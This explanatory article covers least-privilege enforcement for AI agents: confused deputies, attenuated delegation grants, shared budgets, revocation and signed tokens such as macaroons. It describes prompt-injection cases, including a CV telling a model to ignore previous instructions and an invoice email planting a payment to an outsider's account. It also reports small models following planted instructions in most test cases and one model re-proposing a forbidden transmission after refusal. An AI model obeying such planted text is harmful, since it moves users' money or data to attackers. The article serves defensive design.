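# Least-privilege enforcement for AI agents: narrowing delegated authority and checking internal calls

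## Least privilege, capabilities and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns its output into actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or moving money. The model chooses each action after reading text, some of which strangers may have written. The software then carries out the action with credentials that a user or an organisation supplied. Least-privilege enforcement uses software outside the model to restrict what the agent can do with those credentials, which limits the damage a bad choice can cause. Most of the ideas come from operating-system research of the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one computer and programs on it often acted for several of them at once.

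### How a tool-using agent works

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. For example, a mail tool might take a folder name, and a payment tool an account number and an amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the resulting cycle. The model reads the tool definitions and emits a tool call, a structured request to run one function with given arguments. The host, which is the software around the model, runs the function and returns the result to the model's context (all the text the model reads before it produces its next output). The model then emits either another call or a final answer.

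The host, not the model, holds the credentials for the mailbox or the bank account. In a conventional program, a programmer decides in advance how a user's request leads to an action, whereas in an agent the model works this out as it runs. Surapani and colleagues point out that the component choosing the action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. They therefore treat a tool call as a proposal that another component must authorise. They apply this to reads as well as writes, which is sensible because a read can bring private data or hostile text into the context.

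In larger systems, a main agent, or orchestrator, passes subtasks to sub-agents, each of which may have its own context, tools and credentials. Each of these agents is a principal, meaning a person, agent or service to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Surapani and colleagues also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

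### Why planted text can steer the next call

The model's context is one continuous run of text that contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of an email that the mail tool has just fetched. The model computes a likely next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the content is something other than the user's own message.

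*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

The article's title refers to an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine cannot interpret the user's input as a command, whatever the input contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent place for a barrier because they do not separate instructions from data internally. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour instructions from certain sources or by marking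 untrusted passages, but he doubts that these measures will ever rule attacks out. He bases this argument on how the models work and reports no attack rates. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that training demonstrably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions, but that the resulting compliance is probabilistic.

Planted text can affect an agent's next action, because it arrives as the result of one tool call and the model's next output may be another call. If the text has made a payment call more likely, the host may receive a well-formed request that looks exactly like one the user's instructions could have produced. David C advises judging the possible harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

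### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for multi-user computers. Three of these principles recur throughout the work on agents.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason assumes an attacker, so the principle suits agents well, since a model's mistaken call can do the same harm as one induced by an attacker.

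Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A component called a reference monitor does the checking. In an agent, it sits between the model's tool call and the tool. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also concluded that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the requester's authority may have changed.

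The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so nobody has access until a rule grants it. The argument for it is that people notice the resulting mistakes sooner. If a payment tool blocks only the accounts on a banned list, it will send money to a fraudster's new account, and nobody may notice for weeks. If it pays only approved accounts, the likely mistake is that someone forgot to add a real supplier, who will report the missing payment.

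Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a flawless system, and that the principles tend to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

### Permission and authority

The word "privilege" is ambiguous. In a dissertation quoted by the software group Blockchain Commons, Mark Miller found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and saw "an enormous difference between the two". A permission is a right that the system grants directly, such as the right to call one tool. Authority is everything a principal can bring about, directly or through others. A user without permission to open a file may have permission to run a program that can open it, which puts the file within the user's authority.

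Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that their paper deals mostly with direct access, and called this perhaps the chief defect of their approach. A person who may not read a set of figures might still ask a database program for their average. They also asked whether a user called O'Hara could access file X in any way. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's present rights, whether he can change the rule that governs X, whether he can change the rule about who changes that rule, and so on.

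Miller's definitions were informal, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016). Miller and Shapiro had already objected in *Paradigm Regained* that analyses of access control looked only at who holds which right (the access graph). The behaviour of the programs that hold those rights also matters. A finance sub-agent that pays whatever anyone requests gives every requester the use of its whole authority, while one that pays only invoices matching a purchase order gives them the use of a small part of it. An audit that lists each agent's tools would show the same permissions for both.

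### Access-control lists and capabilities

A system has to record who may do what. The standard model is Lampson's access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the allowed operations in the cells. Storing the table by column gives each resource an access-control list of the users and programs that may use it. If the table is stored by row instead, each program holds its own capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves whoever presents it may access the object it names.

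Miller, Yee and Shapiro argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that access-control lists and capabilities, which many computer scientists had considered equivalent, are equivalent only as a snapshot of the table of permissions. Under an access-control list, a program refers to a file by name, and the system separately checks whether that program may use it. The name is therefore separate from the right to use the file, and anyone can supply a name. A capability both identifies the file and authorises access to it.

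Their paper also explains ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential. The system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself if it finds the visitor worthy. Because access-control lists usually name user accounts, a program also tends to run with all of its user's permissions. Miller and colleagues call least privilege infeasible in such systems, although they concede that Lampson's matrix itself allows finer-grained entries. Shapiro had built one of the capability systems that the paper presents as a model.

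Critics of capabilities complained mainly that holders can pass them on without limit and that nobody can take them back. Miller and colleagues answer the second complaint with a construction from 1974. Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol for a while, so she gives him a capability to a forwarder that relays his messages to Carol, and she keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. When she does, Bob still holds his capability, but it no longer gives access to Carol, either to him or to anyone he passed it to.

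They reply to the complaint about unlimited sharing that, in most capability systems, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds one that lets her reach him. This restriction works where the system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. They grant that the complaint is sound where a system cannot tell the two apart. This matters for agents because anyone who copies an access key that is just a string of characters gains the access it grants.

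### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard illustration of what ambient authority can do. Hardy calls it a nearly true story. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. Because the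 compiler had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component broke a rule, since the user was entitled to name an output file and the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and the request to open a file named the file without specifying whose authority applied. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term that now covers any program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority.

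Hardy went through the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse output files in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. That solved the compiler's problem, but other applications soon needed more than two authorities, some of them unrelated to files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

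Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability for STAT alone and have the user supply a capability for the output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for it to supply. Hardy was then senior architect at Key Logic, whose product was a capability system. He gave no figures to support his claims that such systems turned out smaller and performed excellently, but his diagnosis of the compiler doesn't depend on those claims.

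Miller and colleagues caution that although removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, the deputy must still keep track of what each capability is for. A program that tries all its capabilities until one works can be confused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. A programmer can write code that always uses the STAT capability for statistics, but a language model chooses anew each time, based on a context that an attacker may have helped to write. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers can reduce the risk and the impact but cannot remove the flaw.

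### An invoice with a planted request

Surapani and colleagues trace a confused-deputy path through an agent system that reads invoices. In their example, the user authorises only a summary, so any payment exceeds the task. The version below includes payment in the task, which makes the case harder and closer to what people want from an assistant.

1. A user tells an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox and pay those from approved suppliers.
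2. The assistant calls the mail tool, and the host places the messages in its context.
3. One message, from an outsider, contains a planted request to pay an outstanding sum to an account that belongs to no approved supplier.
4. The assistant has no payment tool. It includes the planted item in the list of payments that it sends to a finance sub-agent, which has one.
5. The finance sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
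6. The bank's service verifies the credential and transfers the money.

The outsider only had permission to send an email, but if the model follows the planted text, his authority extends to the company's bank account. The assistant doesn't have permission to pay anyone either, but it has the authority to because the finance sub-agent acts on its requests.

At step 3, the assistant's context combines the user's authority with untrusted text, because it contains both the user's instruction to pay certain suppliers and a stranger's instruction to pay someone else. Surapani and colleagues explain this with two graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of information came from. The inbox belongs to both graphs because the user has authorised the assistant to read it and anyone can use it to write to the assistant.

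The two histories separate at step 4. The list that reaches the finance sub-agent contains an account number and an amount but no provenance, so nothing in it shows that the number came from an outsider's email rather than the supplier register. Like Hardy's compiler, the finance sub-agent then has a name from one party and authority from another. The bank is in a worse position because it can establish only that the credential is genuine.

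Replacing the sub-agent's credential with a capability would not by itself stop the planted request. If the capability covers the whole payment tool, the account number is still a plain string that anyone can supply, and the request goes through as before. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a capability covering an entire email service grants too much.

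## How authority is narrowed when a task is delegated

The finance sub-agent's capability needs limits, such as a list of payees, to stop the planted payment. Those limits must still apply when one agent hands work to another. A capability's set of limits is called its grant. Attenuation means deriving a new capability that permits no more than the original.

Surapani and colleagues describe the risk of delegating a task without narrowing the authority that goes with it. A retrieval agent that only has to summarise a document may inherit permission to change it, and a browser agent authorised to read one page may also be able to submit forms. They found that early proposals agree that authority should narrow with each delegation, but they call this a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

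### What a grant contains

DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) is a reference monitor that checks every action that moves data and every request to delegate. It represents a grant as a tuple of seven fields, G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. When an agent asks to pass on part of its grant, the monitor creates the child grant only if every field satisfies its rule.

| Field | What it records | Rule for the child grant |
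|---|---|---|
| h, holder | The agent that may use the grant | Names the new holder |
| p, purpose | The task, written as a path | The same purpose or a sub-purpose of it |
| L, labels | The kinds of data the holder may move | A subset of the parent's labels |
| O, operations | What the holder may do, such as read or transmit | A subset of the parent's operations |
| S, sinks | Where the holder may send or write data | A subset of the parent's sinks |
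| d, depth | How many further delegations may follow | Strictly less than the parent's depth |
| r, revocation | Whether someone has cancelled the grant | The parent must still be active |

Tran-Truong and colleagues illustrate the rules with a confidential contract. The orchestrator may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and it may send results to the user or to an internal store. To have a worker format the summary, it requests a child grant with the sub-purpose "format", the operations transform and transmit, and the user's reply as the only sink. The monitor allows this. Suppose a clause planted in the contract then causes the orchestrator to request a grant that also includes an outside web address. The monitor rejects this request because the orchestrator's own grant doesn't include that address.

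Some of these fields restrict an agent more reliably than others. Purpose is a string, and the monitor compares the one the agent declares with the one in the grant, but it can't tell whether the action serves that purpose. Labels are supposed to come from connectors, the software that fetches emails or documents, but the prototype's monitor accepts the labels the acting agent declares, so a compromised agent can leave one out. Operations and sinks are harder to misstate because the host performs the operation named in the call and sends the data to the sink named there.

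DelegateGuard's tuple has no spending limit or expiry time, although its designers say a deployment could add expiry as another field. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) includes both but treats the other fields differently. The child keeps exactly the same action and resource as its parent, and its remaining depth must fall. Its call budget and lifetime can stay the same or shrink. A supervisor can therefore give a worker fewer calls or less time, but can't give it access to only part of a resource.

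Any rule of this kind needs a way to decide whether one limit is narrower than another. This is easy for a list of payees, because the monitor only has to check that every name on the child's list is also on the parent's. It is much harder for permissions described in words. For example, whether "search the supplier's correspondence" is narrower than "read the March invoices" depends on what the mailbox contains. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorisation model for delegation between agents, concludes that the general problem of ordering scopes remains domain-specific.

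The monitor can also calculate the child's scope instead of judging one that an agent requests. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure grants the child only what the parent's scope and the child's role both allow. The result can't be wider than the parent's scope, so the monitor has nothing to refuse. But this means an attempt to widen the grant leaves no refusal for an investigator to find, unless the system separately records what the agent asked for.

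### Why no descendant can exceed the root

The rules apply only between a parent and its child, but together they limit the whole delegation chain, the sequence of grants from the user's authorisation to the agent that acts. Let G₀ be the root grant, which comes from that authorisation, and Gₖ a grant k delegations below it. It follows by induction on k that Gₖ never includes a label, operation or sink that G₀ lacks.

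The claim is true when k is zero, because a grant can't exceed itself. If it is true for Gₖ, then Gₖ's sinks are a subset of G₀'s. The monitor creates Gₖ₊₁ only if that grant's sinks are a subset of Gₖ's, so Gₖ₊₁ has no sink that G₀ lacks. The same step works for labels and operations. It also works for purposes, because a sub-purpose of a sub-purpose still lies under the original one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses the same induction for skills, which are add-on packages that can call one another.

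Depth is a whole number that falls by at least one at each delegation, and the monitor blocks delegation from a grant whose depth is zero. A chain from a root grant with depth d can therefore contain at most d delegations. If depth could stay the same, agents could delegate indefinitely, and an investigator might have to trace a very long chain to find out who authorised an action.

The induction depends on who can create grants. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component called the adapter turns the user's task into the root grant, only the monitor can create child grants, and every action that moves data must pass through the monitor. If an agent could reach a tool by another route, the proof would not cover what it did there. The proof also assumes that the root grant is correct. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external sink to the root grant, two-thirds of their attacks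 succeeded.

It also covers only grants that descend from a single root. An agent may still persuade another agent, which holds a grant from a different root, to act for it. The first agent's authority then exceeds its permissions, in Miller's sense of those terms.

### The invoice task with numbers

Suppose the invoice example has three approved suppliers: a paper merchant, a cleaner and a courier. The payee list works like DelegateGuard's set of sinks. The call and lifetime limits work as they do in AgentCap, and the spending limit follows the same rule.

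At 9:00 the user authorises the assistant to pay these suppliers up to £6,000 in total before 10:00. The assistant finds an invoice for £2,500 from the paper merchant and one for £1,500 from the cleaner, and delegates both to the finance sub-agent. The sub-agent pays the merchant and hands the cleaner's invoice to a payment worker.

| Hop | Holder | Payees | Amount | Payment calls | Expires | Remaining depth |
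|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | Assistant | Merchant, cleaner, courier | £6,000 | 6 | 10:00 | 2 |
| Assistant to finance sub-agent | Finance sub-agent | Merchant, cleaner | £4,000 | 2 | 9:25 | 1 |
| Finance sub-agent to worker | Payment worker | Cleaner | £1,500 | 1 | 9:12 | 0 |

Each row grants no more authority than the row above it in any column, and the depth falls each time. An attacker who took control of the payment worker could make it pay the cleaner up to £1,500, once, before 9:12, but couldn't make it pay anyone else or create another agent.

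In the email, the outsider asks for £1,800 to be sent to an account that isn't on the list. Suppose the assistant complies and requests a wider grant for the finance sub-agent, covering the merchant, the cleaner and the new account, with a total of £5,800 and three payment calls. The request is within the limits of £6,000 and six calls, and its expiry time and depth are acceptable. The monitor still refuses it because the assistant's own grant doesn't include the new account. The assistant can then make a second request that leaves the account out.

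The assistant might instead request the proper grant and add the account to the accompanying list of payments. The finance sub-agent then receives the planted item, as in the original example, and may try to pay it. The monitor refuses the payment call because the account isn't among the sub-agent's payees.

Under attenuation, the assistant can't pass on a right that its own grant lacks, so its grant now has to include payment, even though it originally had no permission to pay anyone. The assistant, which reads strangers' emails, therefore holds the widest grant in the chain. The host can reduce the risk by not giving the assistant a payment tool, so that it can delegate the payment right but not use it directly. The assistant could still delegate the right to the wrong agent.

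### When two children spend the same budget

The induction limits what each agent can do, but not what several agents can spend in total. Suppose the user's budget is £6,000, and the assistant creates two finance sub-agents with budgets of £6,000 each. The monitor allows both because neither budget is larger than the assistant's, yet together the sub-agents can spend £12,000. If each sub-agent then creates two workers with the same budget, the seven agents, including the assistant, could spend £42,000 without any grant breaking the rule.

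Agents use up money and calls, and what one agent uses adds to what another uses. The system must therefore either divide the budget among the children or count all their use in one place. Payee lists don't need this treatment because, however many children the assistant creates, their combined lists contain only names from the root's list.

Some published systems do neither. AgentCap requires only that a child's call budget not exceed its parent's, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give no rule for what sibling grants may spend together. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) acknowledges the same gap. The AIP protocol lets agents prove who delegated authority to them, and its budgets cap each token (the credential that carries a grant) rather than keeping a running balance. In Prakash's example, an orchestrator gives a research agent $0.50 from a $5.00 budget. Eleven such grants would total $5.50, but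 all eleven tokens would pass verification. Prakash leaves enforcement of the total to the software running the agents.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, divide the budget instead. Their rule is that the children's budgets must add up to no more than the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts what the parent spends itself:

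parent's own spending + sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's budget

A second induction, starting from the agents at the bottom, shows that this rule keeps total spending within the budget. An agent without children spends no more than its budget. If each child and the agents below it together stay within the child's budget, then the parent's spending plus theirs can't exceed the parent's budget. Under this rule, the assistant could give its two finance sub-agents £3,000 each, or £4,000 and £2,000, if it paid nothing itself.

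Dividing a budget between two sub-agents can leave one with £2,500 unspent while the other can't pay a legitimate invoice. Ye and Tan return whatever an agent has left to a common pool when it finishes, and typically hold back 10–15% of the total for unexpected costs.

A test of the rule used 50 research topics and a chain of three agents, with a budget measured in text tokens. No set of allocations exceeded the total, but the software enforced that limit when it made the allocations, so this result shows only that the software worked as designed. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call finishes, so a single large call can exceed the budget. Payments are easier to control because the call includes the amount, so the monitor can block the payment beforehand.

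Keeping one count for a parent and its children avoids having to guess each child's share. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much of a database an agent can see, records the facts requested under a root grant and all its descendants in one ledger. If a parent and its child request the same fact, the ledger counts it once. FactGate's prototype requires a person to approve every child grant, which limits how many agents can share the ledger. But a second root grant for the same user starts a separate ledger, so the user's total exposure can still grow. *Bounded Agents* also keeps a running record for the whole session, which its infrastructure checks before each action.

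A central count can still fail if two agents check it at the same time. Suppose £6,000 remains and each finance sub-agent wants to spend £4,000. Both read the balance, find enough money, and pay before either records its payment. To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and deduct the amount in one uninterrupted step. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this kind of error with agents that share a budget for model calls. The version without coordination overspent in all 30 trials. Three versions that handled the budget properly, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 trials each.

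Khan also collected 110 reports of budget problems from the public issue trackers of agent software, 63 of which he classed as confirmed overruns. Eleven of the 110 involved agents passing the same budget to several others at once. He searched for projects with such problems, so the figures show that the error recurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is. His remedy uses a programming language that treats a budget as an object with one owner, so a program that gives the same budget to two agents doesn't compile. The ordinary counter performed just as well in the trials, but only because its code was correct.

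Lost messages create a further problem, which Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, illustrate with a budget of two payments:

1. The orchestrator gives workers A and B one payment each, and B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The orchestrator assumes that A has failed and takes back the unused payment.
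4. B receives that payment and makes it.
5. A's original payment goes through after all, which makes three.

The orchestrator divided the budget correctly at every step, but it wrongly treated silence as proof that A hadn't paid. Zhu and Wang's method keeps the money reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, even if the money is never usable again. They also show that when the network splits, agents on both sides can't safely keep spending from one shared pool, so each can spend only what it received before the split.

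Zhu and Wang's design prevented overspending in model checking and in tests that crashed one of two cooperating programs at chosen moments. They claim no evidence from production use. The guarantee requires every payment to pass through a gateway and the payment service to report reliably what it has done.

### Cancelling a grant and everything below it

Suppose the user notices the strange email at 9:08 and cancels the task. The host stops the assistant and the finance sub-agent, but the payment worker's job is already in a queue. The worker starts the job at 9:10. Its own grant lasts until 9:12 and nobody has cancelled it directly, so if the monitor checked only that grant, it would allow the payment.

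When a grant is cancelled, DelegateGuard marks it and every grant descended from it as revoked. Before each action, the monitor also checks the agent's grant and all its ancestors, and it refuses the action if any of them has been revoked. The worker's payment therefore fails at 9:10. AgentCap's gateway also checks for revocation at every hop. The forwarder that Alice can switch off has a similar effect, since switching it off removes access for everyone who received it through the forwarder.

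To check every ancestor, the monitor needs up-to-date records of the whole chain, which are difficult to keep when the agents belong to different organisations. Prakash's first version of AIP therefore relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour instead of a system for revoking them. Short lifetimes reduce the damage, but they don't let the user stop it before the token expires. In the invoice example, if expiry were the only limit, the worker could still pay for four minutes after the user cancelled. If its grant had lasted as long as the finance sub-agent's, it could have paid until 9:25.

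Even immediate revocation can come too late to stop an action that the monitor has already allowed. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in all six agent frameworks it tested, a tool's action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under A2A, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, the receiving agent attempts to cancel a task but "success is not guaranteed".

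*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a task that appears to have ended but can still have effects. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the agent's process exit. But the agent had already queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service, and another worker can still turn that reservation into a completed transaction. Zhu and Wang add a barrier at the service that rejects anything relying on the old authorisation. In their tests, the service accepted an action scheduled before the cancellation in three runs without the barrier. It rejected the action in two runs with the barrier, as well as in one run after a restart and another involving an out-of-date process. These few scripted runs demonstrate the failure and a remedy, but they can't establish how often the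 failure occurs.

A system can also cancel too much. A payment worker might serve two departments that have each authorised it separately. If the first department cancels its task, shutting down the worker would also stop the second department's legitimate payments. If the worker keeps running, it mustn't finish the first department's payments on the second department's authority. Zhu and Wang's system records which authorisation each piece of work relies on, and lets the work continue only if another current authorisation is sufficient by itself. In DelegateGuard, a capability has at most one parent, so the worker would hold a separate capability for each department and lose only the first department's. It would then have to use the right capability for each payment, just as Hardy's compiler needed to use the right authority for each of its two files.

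### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues built their test from five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and following up with a customer. Each workflow requires delegation and has one legitimate sink. The attacker's instructions arrive through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. They lead to one of three violations: sending data to an outside sink, creating a child grant wider than its parent, or acting after revocation. Combining the five workflows, three channels and three violations gives 45 attacked cases. The test also includes a harmless version of each case, because otherwise a monitor that refused everything would get a perfect score.

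DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. Every attack breaks one of the rules that the monitor applies, so any correct implementation would block it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore call this a conformance check, meaning a test of whether the program follows its specification. Their run over 517,401 Enron emails, in which the monitor made no mistakes, is also a conformance check. The monitor decides from labels and sinks and never reads the text, so the run tests whether it works at that scale, not whether it recognises sensitive content. Prakash's 100 attempts to widen a grant, all of which AIP rejected, are a conformance test too.

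The models' behaviour was not fixed in advance. Given the planted instructions, Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. In one multi-turn run, Qwen was refused and given a chance to revise its plan, but it proposed the same forbidden transmission again. The monitor blocked it both times. Both models are small and were released in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would comply, but they do show why the check has to be outside the model.

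A separate comparison tested DelegateGuard against a static allowlist, which permits any action whose sink is on a fixed list for the workflow. Both stop data from going to an unlisted sink, but neither can stop an agent from posting a secret through a sink that is both permitted and public. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores content. In five cases, a worker tried to make its normal transmission after the user had cancelled the orchestrator's task. DelegateGuard denied all five, while the allowlist permitted them because the sink was still on the list. DelegateGuard also denied five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted sink, all of which the allowlist permitted.

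These ten results also follow from the designs, since a list of sinks contains no information about cancelled tasks or kinds of data. The revocation cases are a good reason to record cancellation where the monitor can read it. They are a weaker reason to use capabilities in particular, because an allowlist that also checked whether the task was still open would presumably have denied the same five transmissions. Tracking descent has an advantage when a user cancels one branch of a task and wants the others to continue, but the five replays did not isolate that case.

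## The credentials that carry authority between agents and services

DelegateGuard's monitor can look up every grant because it created them all. A bank that receives a payment request from someone else's agent has no such record. It has to work out from the request and the accompanying credential alone whether the user allowed this payment and whether any agent along the way widened the grant.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual web credential as a pure bearer token, a secret that gives unconditional authority to whoever presents it. Login cookies and API keys work this way, which makes it hard for an agent to share only part of its access. The agent can make requests on a sub-agent's behalf, ask the service to issue a narrower credential, or derive a narrower one from its own. Relaying requests delays each of them, and asking for new credentials makes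 every delegation depend on reaching the issuer. Macaroons were designed so that the holder could derive a narrower credential without contacting the issuer.

### Macaroons

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute that value without the key, or recover the key from the value.

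In the invoice example, the bank could issue a macaroon to the assistant, which would then narrow it for the agents below:

1. The bank picks a random identifier N and a secret root key K. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, N) and gives N and s₀ to the assistant.
2. The assistant writes the caveat c₁, "the payee is the merchant or the cleaner", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It sends N, c₁ and s₁ to the finance sub-agent, but keeps s₀ to itself.
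3. The finance sub-agent writes c₂, "the payee is the cleaner and the amount is at most £1,500", and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It sends N, c₁, c₂ and s₂ to the payment worker.
4. The worker attaches all of this to its payment request. The bank looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks the payment against both caveats.

To remove or change c₂, the worker would need s₁, the signature of the macaroon without c₂. It has only s₂ and can't reverse HMAC to recover s₁. It can add another caveat, because s₂ is the key for computing the next signature. The caveats bind only the agents that received the later versions, so the assistant, which still has s₀, can keep using the wider macaroon.

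The bank also doesn't need to decide whether one scope is narrower than another, because it requires every caveat to hold rather than comparing c₂ with c₁. If a manipulated sub-agent adds a caveat that allows the outsider's account, c₁ still applies, and no payment can satisfy both. But the bank evaluates the caveats separately for each request, so a caveat of £1,500 limits each payment, not the total.

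Some conditions depend on facts that the receiving service doesn't know. For these, Birgisson and colleagues added third-party caveats, which require the holder to obtain fresh proof from another service. In their example, someone emails a link to a private image, and the link works only for people who are logged in to an unrelated service and belong to a certain group there. A payment macaroon could similarly require approval from a fraud-checking service.

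The main drawback of macaroons is that verifying one requires the root key, which can also create new ones. If the user's company wanted its own gateway to check payments before they leave, the bank would have to give the gateway K, and the gateway could then issue itself a macaroon without any caveats. Macaroons also lack a standard format, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them.

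### Verifying without the issuer's secret

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but the public key can't be used to create signatures. The company's gateway could therefore check the bank's tokens without being able to issue any.

Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes Biscuit as macaroons rebuilt with public-key cryptography. According to the documentation for Biscuit's Rust library, a token is a list of blocks, and its holder can restrict it further by adding a block, without contacting the issuer. If someone changes or removes a block, the signature no longer verifies.

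Clever Cloud, a hosting company, also found macaroon caveats awkward to use because a caveat is just a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit instead has a policy language based on Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and rules. Every service that checks a token therefore needs an interpreter for that language. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts the project, which has versions for several programming languages.

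### Tokens that name tools and arguments

Neither macaroons nor Biscuit has a built-in way to represent a tool call. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format that does. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its sole author works at the company Tenuo, and the draft is not the product of an IETF working group. The 15 June 2026 revision expires on 17 December.

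An attenuating authorisation token, or AAT, is a signed record that lists which tools its holder may call and with what argument values. It also contains the holder's public key, an expiry time, the token's depth in the delegation chain, the maximum depth and, unless it is the root token, a hash of its parent. The payment worker's token might allow it to call the payment tool only with the cleaner as payee and an amount of at most £1,500.

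If a token restricts any argument of a tool, the monitor must reject calls to that tool that contain an argument the token doesn't mention. An agent therefore can't get around a limit on the payee by filling in an optional field that redirects the money. If the token names a tool but no arguments, the agent may call that tool with any values, even if the issuer simply forgot to add restrictions.

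To delegate, the finance sub-agent writes a new token with narrower limits, inserts the worker's public key and the hash of its own token, and signs the result with its own private key. It doesn't need to contact the issuer. The worker then presents the full chain with its payment request, and the monitor at the bank checks it as follows:

1. It verifies the root token's signature with a public key that it already trusts.
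2. It verifies each later token's signature with the holder's key from the token before, which shows that the previous holder made the delegation.
3. It compares each token with its parent. The depth must have risen by exactly one without passing the maximum, the expiry time can't be later, and the tools and argument limits can't be wider.
4. It checks that the hash in each token matches its parent.
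5. It checks the requested tool and arguments against the last token.
6. It verifies a fresh signature from the worker, which proves that the worker has the private key for that token.

The monitor refuses the call if any step fails. If the assistant had added the outsider's account to the sub-agent's token, the chain would fail at step 3.

The hash matters when an agent works for more than one client, such as the two departments. Suppose the finance sub-agent holds a grant from each department and derives the worker's token from the first grant. The sub-agent's key is the same in both grants, so without the hash the worker could present its token as derived from the second grant, even after the first department had cancelled its task.

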